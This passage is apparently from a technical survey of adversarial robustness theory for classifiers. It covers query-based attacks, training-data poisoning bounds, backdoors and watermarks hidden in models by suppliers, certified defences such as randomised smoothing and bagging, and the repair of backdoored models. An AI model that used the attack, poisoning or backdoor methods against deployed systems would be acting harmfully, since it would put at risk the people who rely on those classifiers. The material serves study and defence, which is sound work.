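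On average, each change the attacker makes raises the probability by at least τ compared with leaving the coordinate alone. The probability can rise by only 1 − μ in total, so the expected number of changes is at most (1 − μ)/τ. Setting τ in proportion to μ/√n makes the attack unlikely to fail and keeps the number of changes proportional to √n/μ.

The attacker can estimate the probability of an error by completing the input at random many times and checking how often the classifier errs, which lets the attack run in polynomial time. The general attack of Kalai and colleagues took exponential time, and its adversary couldn't choose between heads and tails. An attacker on a classifier needs a particular outcome, an error, and can force it because the attacker sees each value before deciding whether to replace it.

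### The scale for 10,000 coordinates

To raise the error rate from μ to ρ, the attack needs an average of at most

b = (2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

changes. The table gives this bound for raising the error rate from 10 to 99 per cent.

| Coordinates n | Bound on average changes | Share of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,600 | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 46,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000,000 | 460,000 | 0.46% |

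The bound is weak for 10,000 coordinates. An attacker could instead draw fresh random strings until the classifier got one wrong, which would take about ten tries, and submit that string. It would differ from the original in about 5,000 places, only slightly more than the 4,600 in the theorem. If the error rate is below about 4.6 per cent, the bound exceeds 10,000 and is uninformative, since two strings can't differ in more than 10,000 places.

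Much of this weakness comes from the proof. With exact probabilities, the argument gives about 2,700 changes, and the theorem's figure is larger to allow for errors in estimating them. Even 2,700 is about ten times the 260 changes within which an error is known to exist. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives a polynomial-time attack that matches the existence bound up to a constant factor and also works for much lower error rates.

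A polynomial-time attack can still need a great many queries. In the 10,000-bit example, τ is about 0.0003, so the attacker has to detect changes of 0.03 percentage points in the probability of an error. Estimating one probability to within 0.0001 takes roughly ten million random completions, and the attacker has to do this for each of the 10,000 coordinates, which takes about 100 billion queries in total. A server could easily refuse to answer that many, but an attacker who has a copy of the classifier can run them on their own computer.

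### Why a secret key inside the classifier doesn't help

The attack uses the classifier only to get labels, and the proof holds for every function from inputs to labels, including functions that contain a hidden code, scramble their inputs with a secret key or run a cipher.

This rules out a guarantee that a secret protects every task and every classifier against any polynomial number of queries. It is consistent with the weaker guarantee for the random-code ensemble, which covers only a few queries.

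A classifier that can abstain is still vulnerable if it has even a small constant rate of undetected errors and n is large enough. Suppose the attacker succeeds only if the classifier gives a wrong label without abstaining. The same proof applies, with μ now meaning the rate of undetected errors on natural inputs. If a classifier would mislabel 10 per cent of inputs but abstains on nine-tenths of those, μ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the bound on the number of changes becomes ten times larger. The theorem doesn't apply if the classifier never gives a wrong label to a natural input.

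### How the signature wrapper escapes

The theorem does not apply to the signature wrapper because the parts of the wrapper's inputs depend on each other. The signature must match both the picture and the key. To estimate its chances of success, the attacker would have to complete a partly altered input at random. If the key and the altered picture are already fixed, a natural completion includes a valid signature on that picture, which the attacker would have to forge.

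The wrapper must still abstain on pictures with invalid signatures, because otherwise an attacker could alter a picture and ignore its signature.

Photographs also fall outside the theorem, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Garg and colleagues also note that the result covers only attacks limited by the number of coordinates they change. Such an attack can replace a coordinate with any other value, whereas the usual limit for photographs allows a small change to every pixel value.

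The attack also needs the true labels of the inputs it tries, because it looks for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For photographs, that could mean asking a person for labels billions of times. An attacker who only wants to change the classifier's output doesn't need true labels, and Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that their method also covers this case. The starting probability is then the share of inputs that already receive the desired label. Like any attack judged only by a change of output, this one can "succeed" even against a classifier that makes no errors.

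Independence is a more natural assumption for training data, which machine-learning theory usually treats as independent draws. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody use the same method to show that an attacker who replaces about √m of the m training examples with other correctly labelled examples can make a chosen test input almost certain to be misclassified. The result applies when the training method is deterministic and already misclassifies that input with constant probability over the choice of training data.

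For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the bound for raising that probability from 10 to 99 per cent is about 10,300 replacements, or a fifth of the data. The attacker would also have to retrain the model for every estimate, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. But it covers photographs and applies to any wrapper whose training is deterministic once its secret is fixed, if the attacker can run that training with the same secret.

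### A computational gap implies hard problems

In the other direction, Garg and colleagues proved that if limited attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones against some classifier, then some problems in NP are hard on average. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. "Hard on average" means that an efficient program can generate instances that nearly always have a solution, but every efficient solver nearly always fails to find one.

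Suppose unlimited attackers succeed with probability at least β and limited ones with probability at most α. Let ε = β − α be the gap, which must not shrink faster than 1 over some fixed power of n. The proof builds the hard problems in three stages:

1. Train a classifier h and draw a labelled example (x, y). Write a logical formula that is true exactly when its variables describe an allowed alteration of x that fools h. This is possible because anyone can quickly check whether an alteration is allowed and whether it works. The formula has a solution with probability at least β, but an efficient solver finds one with probability at most α.
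2. Generate n/ε² such formulas and ask for solutions to a share (α + β)/2 of them. This combined problem almost always has a solution, and every efficient solver fails with probability at least about ε/3.
3. Generate about 2n/ε of these combined problems and require solutions to all of them. An efficient solver now has only a negligible chance.

For example, take α = 5 per cent, β = 45 per cent and n = 256. The second stage has 1,600 formulas, of which about 720 have solutions, and asks for solutions to 400. A solver who worked on each formula separately would solve about 80, but one who worked on them together might do better, so the proof has to cover that case too. Suppose a solver reached 400 more than 87 per cent of the time. Then someone with a single formula to solve could hide it at a random position among 1,599 others, run the solver, and get a solution to it about 22 per cent of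 the time. That would contradict the limit of 5 per cent.

The proof requires the attacker to have white-box access to h, a condition that the theorem doesn't state. This is because the formula in the first stage contains a full description of h. The security game of Garg and colleagues gives the attacker only black-box access by default, so the conclusion can fail there. Suppose training draws a random 128-bit password, and the classifier gives a wrong label whenever 128 particular bits of the input match it. An attacker who sees only labels has almost no chance of finding the password unless it has unlimited queries and can try every possibility. The formula is still easy to solve, because it contains the password.

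A gap that comes from a secret therefore does not imply that hard problems exist. The random-code ensemble is consistent with this, since its guarantee holds however much computing time the attacker has. By contrast, a proof that some classifier resists efficient white-box attackers much better than it resists computationally unlimited ones would also prove that P ≠ NP.

Hard-on-average problems are not known to be enough for cryptography. To use a one-way function, someone picks x and computes f(x), which creates a hard problem together with its solution. In the construction of Garg and colleagues, whoever trains the classifier creates a hard problem without learning its solution, which would be an adversarial example. They leave open whether computational robustness also implies one-way functions.

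### When a robust classifier is too hard to learn

So far, the hard problem has been the attacker's. Two papers by overlapping groups ask whether the defender's problem could be the hard one. The first, by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, considered four explanations for the failure to train robust classifiers:

- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
- There is enough data, but finding one takes too much computing.
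- Nobody has come up with the right algorithm yet.

They supported the third with a task that has a robust classifier, but one that no efficient learner can find using only averages over the data. The result doesn't cover other kinds of learners. The robust classifier also tolerated only very small changes, of length less than about √(log n), while the inputs had length up to about √n.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthened both parts of the result with a simpler construction. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from a random one. In the paper's first task, half of the inputs are random n-bit strings, and the other half are the generator's outputs on n/2-bit seeds. The classifier must decide which kind it has received.

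With n = 1,000, at most 2^500 of the 2^1000 possible strings are outputs of the generator. Suppose a classifier answers "generated" whenever a string is within 50 flips of some output. It recognises every generated string even after an attacker flips any 50 bits. An attacker who flips up to 50 bits of a random string can fool it only if the original string was within 100 flips of an output, which has a probability of less than one in two billion. This classifier is therefore very robust, but it would have to search through 2^500 seeds. No efficient classifier can do much better than guessing, even without an attacker.

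The second task adds a key that makes classification efficient. It uses the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which works modulo N, the product of two secret primes. Starting from a square modulo N, the generator repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square, and outputs 1 if the root is odd and 0 if it is even. In a toy example with N = 7 × 11 = 77 and a starting value of 4, the next number is 9, since 9² = 81 leaves remainder 4 after division by 77. The next two numbers are 25 and 16, so the output bits are 1, 1 and 0.

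Each generated input contains the seed followed by the output bits. Anyone who knows the two primes can recompute the bits from the seed and check whether they match. Under the quadratic residuosity assumption (roughly, that squares modulo N are hard to recognise), no efficient program can distinguish the bits from random ones without the primes. A number of examples proportional to n is enough to identify the right classifier, but no efficient learner can find it.

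Bubeck and colleagues add a coordinate that reveals the label but is small enough for the attacker to reverse within its budget. This makes ordinary classification trivial, but robust classification remains as hard as before because a learner can't rely on the extra coordinate. Limiting the attacker's computing time doesn't help the defender, since the attack takes a single step.

Bubeck and colleagues say their key-based task has a classifier that is both efficient and maximally robust, but they argue for each property using a different classifier. The efficient classifier reads the seed from the input, so changing many bits of the seed makes it compute unrelated output bits, and trying every possible correction would take too long. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan dealt with this problem in 2019 by constructing tasks in which an efficient classifier tolerates large changes but is too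 hard to learn. One of their constructions needs only one-way functions.

These results also apply to wrappers. An efficient wrapper combined with an efficient training method is itself an efficient training method, so it can't learn a robust classifier for any of these tasks.

Degwekar and colleagues also found that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient method can learn, then one-way functions exist. They call this a win-win result because, for any task with an efficient robust classifier, researchers can either learn one efficiently or use the task to build cryptography. This is a stronger conclusion than the one Garg and colleagues reached for attacks, probably because whoever sets up the learning task knows the key to the robust classifier, and so creates the hard problem together with its solution.

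### One attack for all defenders, or a published defence

A different win-win result concerns attackers who may submit any input at all, without a perturbation budget. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task with two labels has at least one of the following:

- a transferable attack of size about S, which fools all defenders smaller than about √S while its inputs look natural to them;
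- an adversarial defence of size about S, which publishes a classifier and a flagging rule and withstands all attackers smaller than about √S.

The winning side needs roughly the square of its opponent's resources, again measured in logic gates. For example, an attacker might need about 10^24 gates to be sure of beating every defender with up to 10^12, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, an earlier paper by Gluch et al., included a third possibility, a watermark. The owner of a model hides a backdoor in it and later sends a suspected thief natural-looking inputs that trigger errors in stolen copies. Removing the watermark means making the copy robust to these inputs, so a watermark that nobody can remove is evidence that the model is hard to defend. Gluch et al. observe that a watermark of this kind can be turned into a transferable attack on the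 same defenders, which leaves only two possibilities.

The proof treats the conflict as a zero-sum game between all small attackers and all small defenders. Attacker A produces an input, and defender B returns a label and may flag the input as suspicious. Leaving out a small safety margin, the defender's score is

Pr[B's label is correct]/(1 − c) + (difference in B's flag rates)/s.

The difference is between B's flag rates on the attacker's inputs and on natural ones. The constants c and s set the standard for a successful attack. The rest of the proof goes as follows:

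1. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, the game has a value that each side can secure by choosing its program at random in the right way.
2. There are exponentially many programs to choose from, but a theorem of Lipton and Young shows that a random choice among relatively few is nearly as good. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of opposing programs, which is roughly proportional to their size. The mixture therefore contains about √S programs of size about √S, for a total of about S.
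3. If the value of the game is below 1, the attackers' mixture is a transferable attack. Both terms of the score are below 1 against every small defender, so each defender errs with probability above c, and its flag rates differ by less than s.
4. If the value is at least 1, the defenders have a good mixture, and the proof uses it to build the flagging rule.

The published classifier f is a single classifier from the ordinary training method, not a mixture of smaller models. The mixture of small defenders appears only in the flagging rule, which uses a private coin toss to choose between two checks. One check flags an input if a defender drawn from the mixture would flag it. The other flags an input if that defender's label disagrees with f. The construction is a wrapper that leaves the base classifier's labels unchanged and adds a detector.

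Studying f doesn't necessarily make an attacker stronger than the attackers in the game, who don't see it. The game includes programs large enough to run the public training method, obtain a classifier from the same distribution and run the same attack on it.

If an attack gets past the first check, the mixture must label most of the attack's inputs correctly, since otherwise the mixture's score would be too low. If f is often wrong on those inputs, it often disagrees with the mixture, and the second check flags them at an unusual rate. If there are few disagreements, f is mostly right. Either way, the defence meets its definition, which requires only one of these outcomes for each attacker.

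The guarantees are weaker than this may suggest. The next table compares the two theorems' constants at two settings, with an ordinary error rate of 1 per cent in the new result. The attack columns apply if the task has a transferable attack, and the defence columns if it has a defence.

| Result | Attack: defenders' error rate | Attack: difference in flag rates | Defence: classifier's error rate | Defence: difference in flag rates |
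|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, with watermarks | At least 0.21 | Below 0.58 | Below 0.92 | At least 0.0005 |
| New | At least 0.21 | Below 0.02 | Below 0.54 | At least 0.001 |
| Earlier, with watermarks | At least 0.10 | Below 0.80 | Below 0.44 | At least 0.000005 |
| New | At least 0.10 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.25 | At least 0.00005 |

The new attack guarantees are much better than the old ones. In the earlier theorem, improving the guarantee for one side worsened the other, so at least one was always weak. But a two-label classifier that is wrong 54 per cent of the time does worse than random guessing. In the last row, the classifier may err on nearly a quarter of the attacker's inputs. If it errs on more, the defence guarantees only that the flag rates differ by at least 1 in 20,000. If the rule flags half of natural inputs, an operator would need about 100 million inputs for that difference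 to equal one standard error.

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the attack or the defence. Lipton and Young's result shows that a suitable small mixture exists, but searching all programs of the relevant size for one is infeasible. Gluch and colleagues call the theorem good news either way, since people can use a defence if one exists and stop looking if none does. But the theorem only justifies giving up on defenders far smaller than the attacker, and a defender with similar resources might still succeed.

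Some simple tasks have a defence that needs neither the game nor a hardness assumption. Suppose inputs are whole numbers and the label is 1 for every number from an unknown threshold upwards. The threshold must lie between the largest training example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. Any classifier that fits the examples can be wrong only within that gap, so flagging every input in the gap catches every error, whatever the attacker's computing power. With 1,000 random training examples, this flags about 0.2 per cent of natural inputs.

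Gluch et al. proved that a task with a transferable attack can supply essential parts of an encryption system. Their attacker had to beat defenders with as much computing power as it had, because an attacker with quadratically more may win through that advantage alone.

The proof of the new theorem also depends on each input having one correct label. If an input can have several correct answers, as when a program writes text, f and the mixture can disagree without either being wrong. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct such a task that has neither a transferable attack nor a published defence when the advantage is slightly less than quadratic. A defender can still protect it by doing extra computation after seeing each input. Whether classification tasks can also lack both when the advantage is smaller remains open.

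### Extending a task to help either side

Cryptography can give one side a much clearer victory if the task is redesigned. The signature wrapper extends any classification task to one with a computationally robust classifier. Gluch and colleagues add an encrypted bit that can secretly reverse the label, which extends any two-label task to one with a transferable attack that changes flag rates only negligibly. Neither extension makes the ordinary task harder to learn.

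The two extensions can be combined by signing the picture together with its encrypted bit. The outcome depends on the security game. In the game of Garg and colleagues, the attacker receives a signed input and can change only a limited number of bits. If it replaces the encrypted bit, the signature becomes invalid and the classifier abstains. In the game of Gluch and colleagues, the attacker supplies the whole input, so it can encrypt a new bit, generate a fresh signing key and re-sign everything. The classifier accepts the signature and is wrong about half the time.

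## What do wrappers guarantee without any secret or hardness assumption?

Some wrappers guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the label, even if the attacker has unlimited computing time and knows everything about the classifier. The keyed and signed constructions lack this information-theoretic robustness. Wrappers that have it protect only against small changes, work only for simple tasks, or need a base training method that is already robust on its training data.

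### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing is the best-known of these wrappers. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the base classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, state the standard guarantee, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. Suppose the base classifier gives the winning label with probability p > 1/2. Then no change of ℓ2 length less than

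R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

alters the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve to its left.

For example, suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5, and the base classifier answers "frog" on 90 per cent of noisy copies. The certified radius is then R = σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If a flat boundary separates "frog" from everything else and 90 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the frog side, the image is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, and an attacker has to move it that far before "frog" loses its majority. The theorem shows that with any other base classifier that has the same 90 per cent, the attacker has to move the image at least as far.

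The server can only estimate p by sampling. If the classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies "frog", then p is at least 0.89 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of 0.61. If the vote is too close, the usual procedure abstains.

Smoothing has no lasting secret, but it needs fresh noise for each query. If the server reused the same 10,000 noise patterns and the attacker knew them, the attacker could search for an image on which the majority vote over those patterns was wrong.

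### Putting a denoiser in front

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so its votes split and the radius is small or zero. One remedy is to train the classifier on noisy images. Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Smoothing*, instead put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together are a base classifier. The method needs only query access to the existing classifier, and they used it to defend the image-recognition services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

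Newer versions use a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise step by step. The wrapper finds the step that corresponds to noise of strength σ, has the model predict the noise, and subtracts the prediction all at once (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*).

The cleaned image differs slightly from the original, which may cause the base classifier to make errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier on the cases where denoising hurt its predictions most. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of images with a correct label and a radius of at least 1 from 23.0 to 46.6 per cent. Smoothing works with any base classifier, but the size of the guarantee depends heavily on which one is used.

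### Certified accuracy in practice

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The table shows Sun and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10. The first three rows use an existing classifier with a diffusion denoiser. In the last row, a second smoothed model chooses the noise level for each image, and the classifier has had extra training.

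| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Chosen per image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

The zeros come from the sampling. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the server can establish with 99.9 per cent confidence only that p is at least 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

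These radii are small by the usual standard for images. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 out of 255 gives a change of length 1.74. At radius 1.75, the best classifier in the table has a certified accuracy of 8.8 per cent. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a certified accuracy of 10 per cent, because that label is right for 10 per cent of the images and no attack can change it. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) warns that such a constant classifier can have a misleadingly high certified accuracy, and recommends always reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy.

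On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues report certified accuracies of 74 per cent at radius 0.5, 64 per cent at radius 1 and 40 per cent at radius 2. They tested only 100 images, so each figure could easily be off by 5 points. Sun and colleagues report 52.4 per cent at radius 1 for an existing classifier with σ = 0.5. Smoothing also lowers ordinary accuracy. That classifier has a certified accuracy of 74.4 per cent at radius 0, while *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports 88.6 per cent for a large model of the same type without smoothing.

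Certifying a label takes a lot of computing. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds on a high-end graphics card to certify each CIFAR-10 image using 10,000 noisy copies, while a label without a certificate needs only about 100 copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster, using a linear approximation of the network around each image. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling by building a network whose output can't change faster than its input. Its certificates are exact, but every layer has to obey this limit, so the method isn't a wrapper.

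### Why a certificate is not yet security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A certificate gives a distance within which the label stays the same, but it doesn't show that the label is right. If an attacker has already altered an image of a frog so that the model labels it "truck", the altered image can also have a certified radius.

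This objection applies to certificates issued in use, not to test figures. A tester starts from unaltered images with known labels, so certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is a lower limit on accuracy against attackers who stay within 0.5, apart from a small risk of sampling error. A server sees only the image it receives. If that image has a certified radius of 0.6, the original would have received the same label provided the attacker moved it by at most 0.5, but the attacker may have moved it further.

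Cullen and colleagues give several further reasons:

- Certificates can help attackers, because a published radius shows where not to look for adversarial examples. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.
- A guarantee for one measure of distance translates poorly into another. An ℓ2 radius of 0.61 on CIFAR-10 covers a change to every colour value of less than 3 out of 255. Rotating or shifting the image usually falls outside the guarantee entirely.
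- Many certified radii are so small that people still wouldn't notice a change large enough to escape them.
- The word "guarantee" may persuade operators that they need no other protection.

They also consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They accept this, but think overconfidence is likely to cancel the benefit. That claim is a prediction, since they offer no measurements of how operators behave, but the technical points don't depend on it.

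### Making a robust learner by bagging

Another kind of wrapper works on the training method. Bagging trains many models on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by voting. Boosting trains models in sequence, giving more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. Montasser (2026) proves in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that bagging can produce a robust classifier even when each individual model is fragile.

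The theorem concerns a fixed class of classifiers, such as all straight lines that divide a plane. The VC dimension d of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For straight lines, d is 3, because lines can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen. The dual VC dimension d* swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in the class that together give every possible pattern of answers as the input varies.

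The base learner has to do more than an ordinary one. Given the training examples and the set of allowed alterations, it must return the member of the class that an attacker can fool on the fewest training examples. Montasser assumes that some member of the class is never fooled, so the base learner can always reach zero. With n training examples, the wrapper then does the following:

1. Pick a random number t between n/4 and n − 1.
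2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
3. Run the base learner on them.
4. Repeat this for a number of models proportional to d*, plus a few more for higher confidence, and return the majority vote.

The probability that a new input has any successful alteration is then at most a constant times d/n, plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. This bound holds for any set of alterations, even an infinite one, as long as the base learner has access to the set during training.

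A single model that is perfect on its training data may still have a weak spot near almost every new input. Montasser shows that different models rarely share weak spots, so for a typical input, even the worst alteration fools only a small fraction of the models and the majority is right.

In 2019 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved a similar result with boosting, but their method needed a number of examples exponential in d and about n^d runs of the base learner. Bagging needs far fewer, and the runs can happen in parallel. Some classes still require many models, while ordinary learning needs only three. In the worst case d* is 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 for d = 10, and Montasser proves that for some such classes no method with fewer than d* runs can succeed, however much data it has.

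The theorem is a useful guide for neural networks, but its guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them because adversarial training only approximates the required base learner. The VC dimension of a large network is also far greater than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so the bound is meaningless for that dataset. For some of the cryptographic tasks where robust learning is infeasible, no efficient base learner of the required kind can exist.

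### Repairing a classifier from an untrusted supplier

A supplier can hide a backdoor in a model, so that it works well on ordinary inputs but misbehaves on inputs the supplier chooses. Smoothing doesn't help if the supplier has corrupted the model's answers everywhere around the chosen input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses queries far from that input, at random points where the model is probably right.

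They illustrate the idea with a program P that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, the wrapper picks a random u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P again to add the results. The three calls are all correct at least 55 per cent of the time, so repeating this and taking the majority answer gives the correct sum almost every time.

The same approach works for a model that predicts a number, if the true values are close to a linear function and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. To predict the value at x, the wrapper does the following:

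1. Draw two random points on a line through x, in such a way that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input.
2. Ask the model for its values at both points and extend the straight line through those values back to x.
3. Repeat, and return the median.

The wrapper needs no training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input values n, but it loses precision. In many dimensions, the two points tend to lie close together and far from x, so small errors grow when the wrapper extrapolates back to x. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the model has to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 3,072 input values, the model's error there must be about 61,000 times smaller than δ. For polynomials of degree k, the wrapper uses k + 1 points on each line, and the loss of precision grows roughly like (nk²)^k.

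The labels of photographs are unlikely to follow a linear function. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) allows much more complicated boundaries but requires inputs that follow a bell curve. Its method labels fresh random inputs with the untrusted classifier and learns a robust replacement from them. The replacement's answers stay close to the original's if the original is close to some robust classifier. For a fixed permitted extra error ε, the running time is polynomial in the number of input values, but the exponent grows at least like 1/ε². At ε = 0.1 the exponent is around 100, so no computer could run the method on image-sized inputs.

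Lange and colleagues also describe unpublished work by Cai and others that needs no assumption about how the inputs are distributed. The method shrinks the radius of robustness by a factor of √n, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. A loss of roughly this size is unavoidable in that setting.

### Comparison with keyed and signed wrappers

| Wrapper | Needed from the base model | Changes covered | Model runs per prediction | If a secret leaks |
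|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Consistent, correct labels under noise | ℓ2 length below R | About 100, or 10,000 with a certificate | No lasting secret |
| Bagging | Robust fit to the training data | Any set known in training | Proportional to d* | No secret |
| Repair of a linear predictor | High precision on most inputs | Any change within the input region | Independent of input size | No lasting secret |
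| Random-code ensemble | Accuracy and resistance on random splits | Those the security assumption covers | 1,000 in the earlier example | The proof no longer applies |
| Keyed vision transformers | Accuracy on scrambled images | No proof; tests up to 8/255 | 4 or 5 | Two of four keys defeat it on most images |
| Signature wrapper | Ordinary accuracy | A fixed share of the input's bits | 1, plus a signature check | The attacker can sign altered images |

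The signature wrapper covers by far the largest image changes with the least computing, but it does so by abstaining. Smoothing has the harder task of returning the original label for every altered image within the radius.

A classifier that runs on customers' own devices benefits from having no secret, because keys and codes are hard to protect there. But the guarantee covers only images within the certified radius. Beyond that radius, an attacker with a copy of a smoothed classifier can generate noisy images and follow the gradient of the vote without sending the owner any queries.
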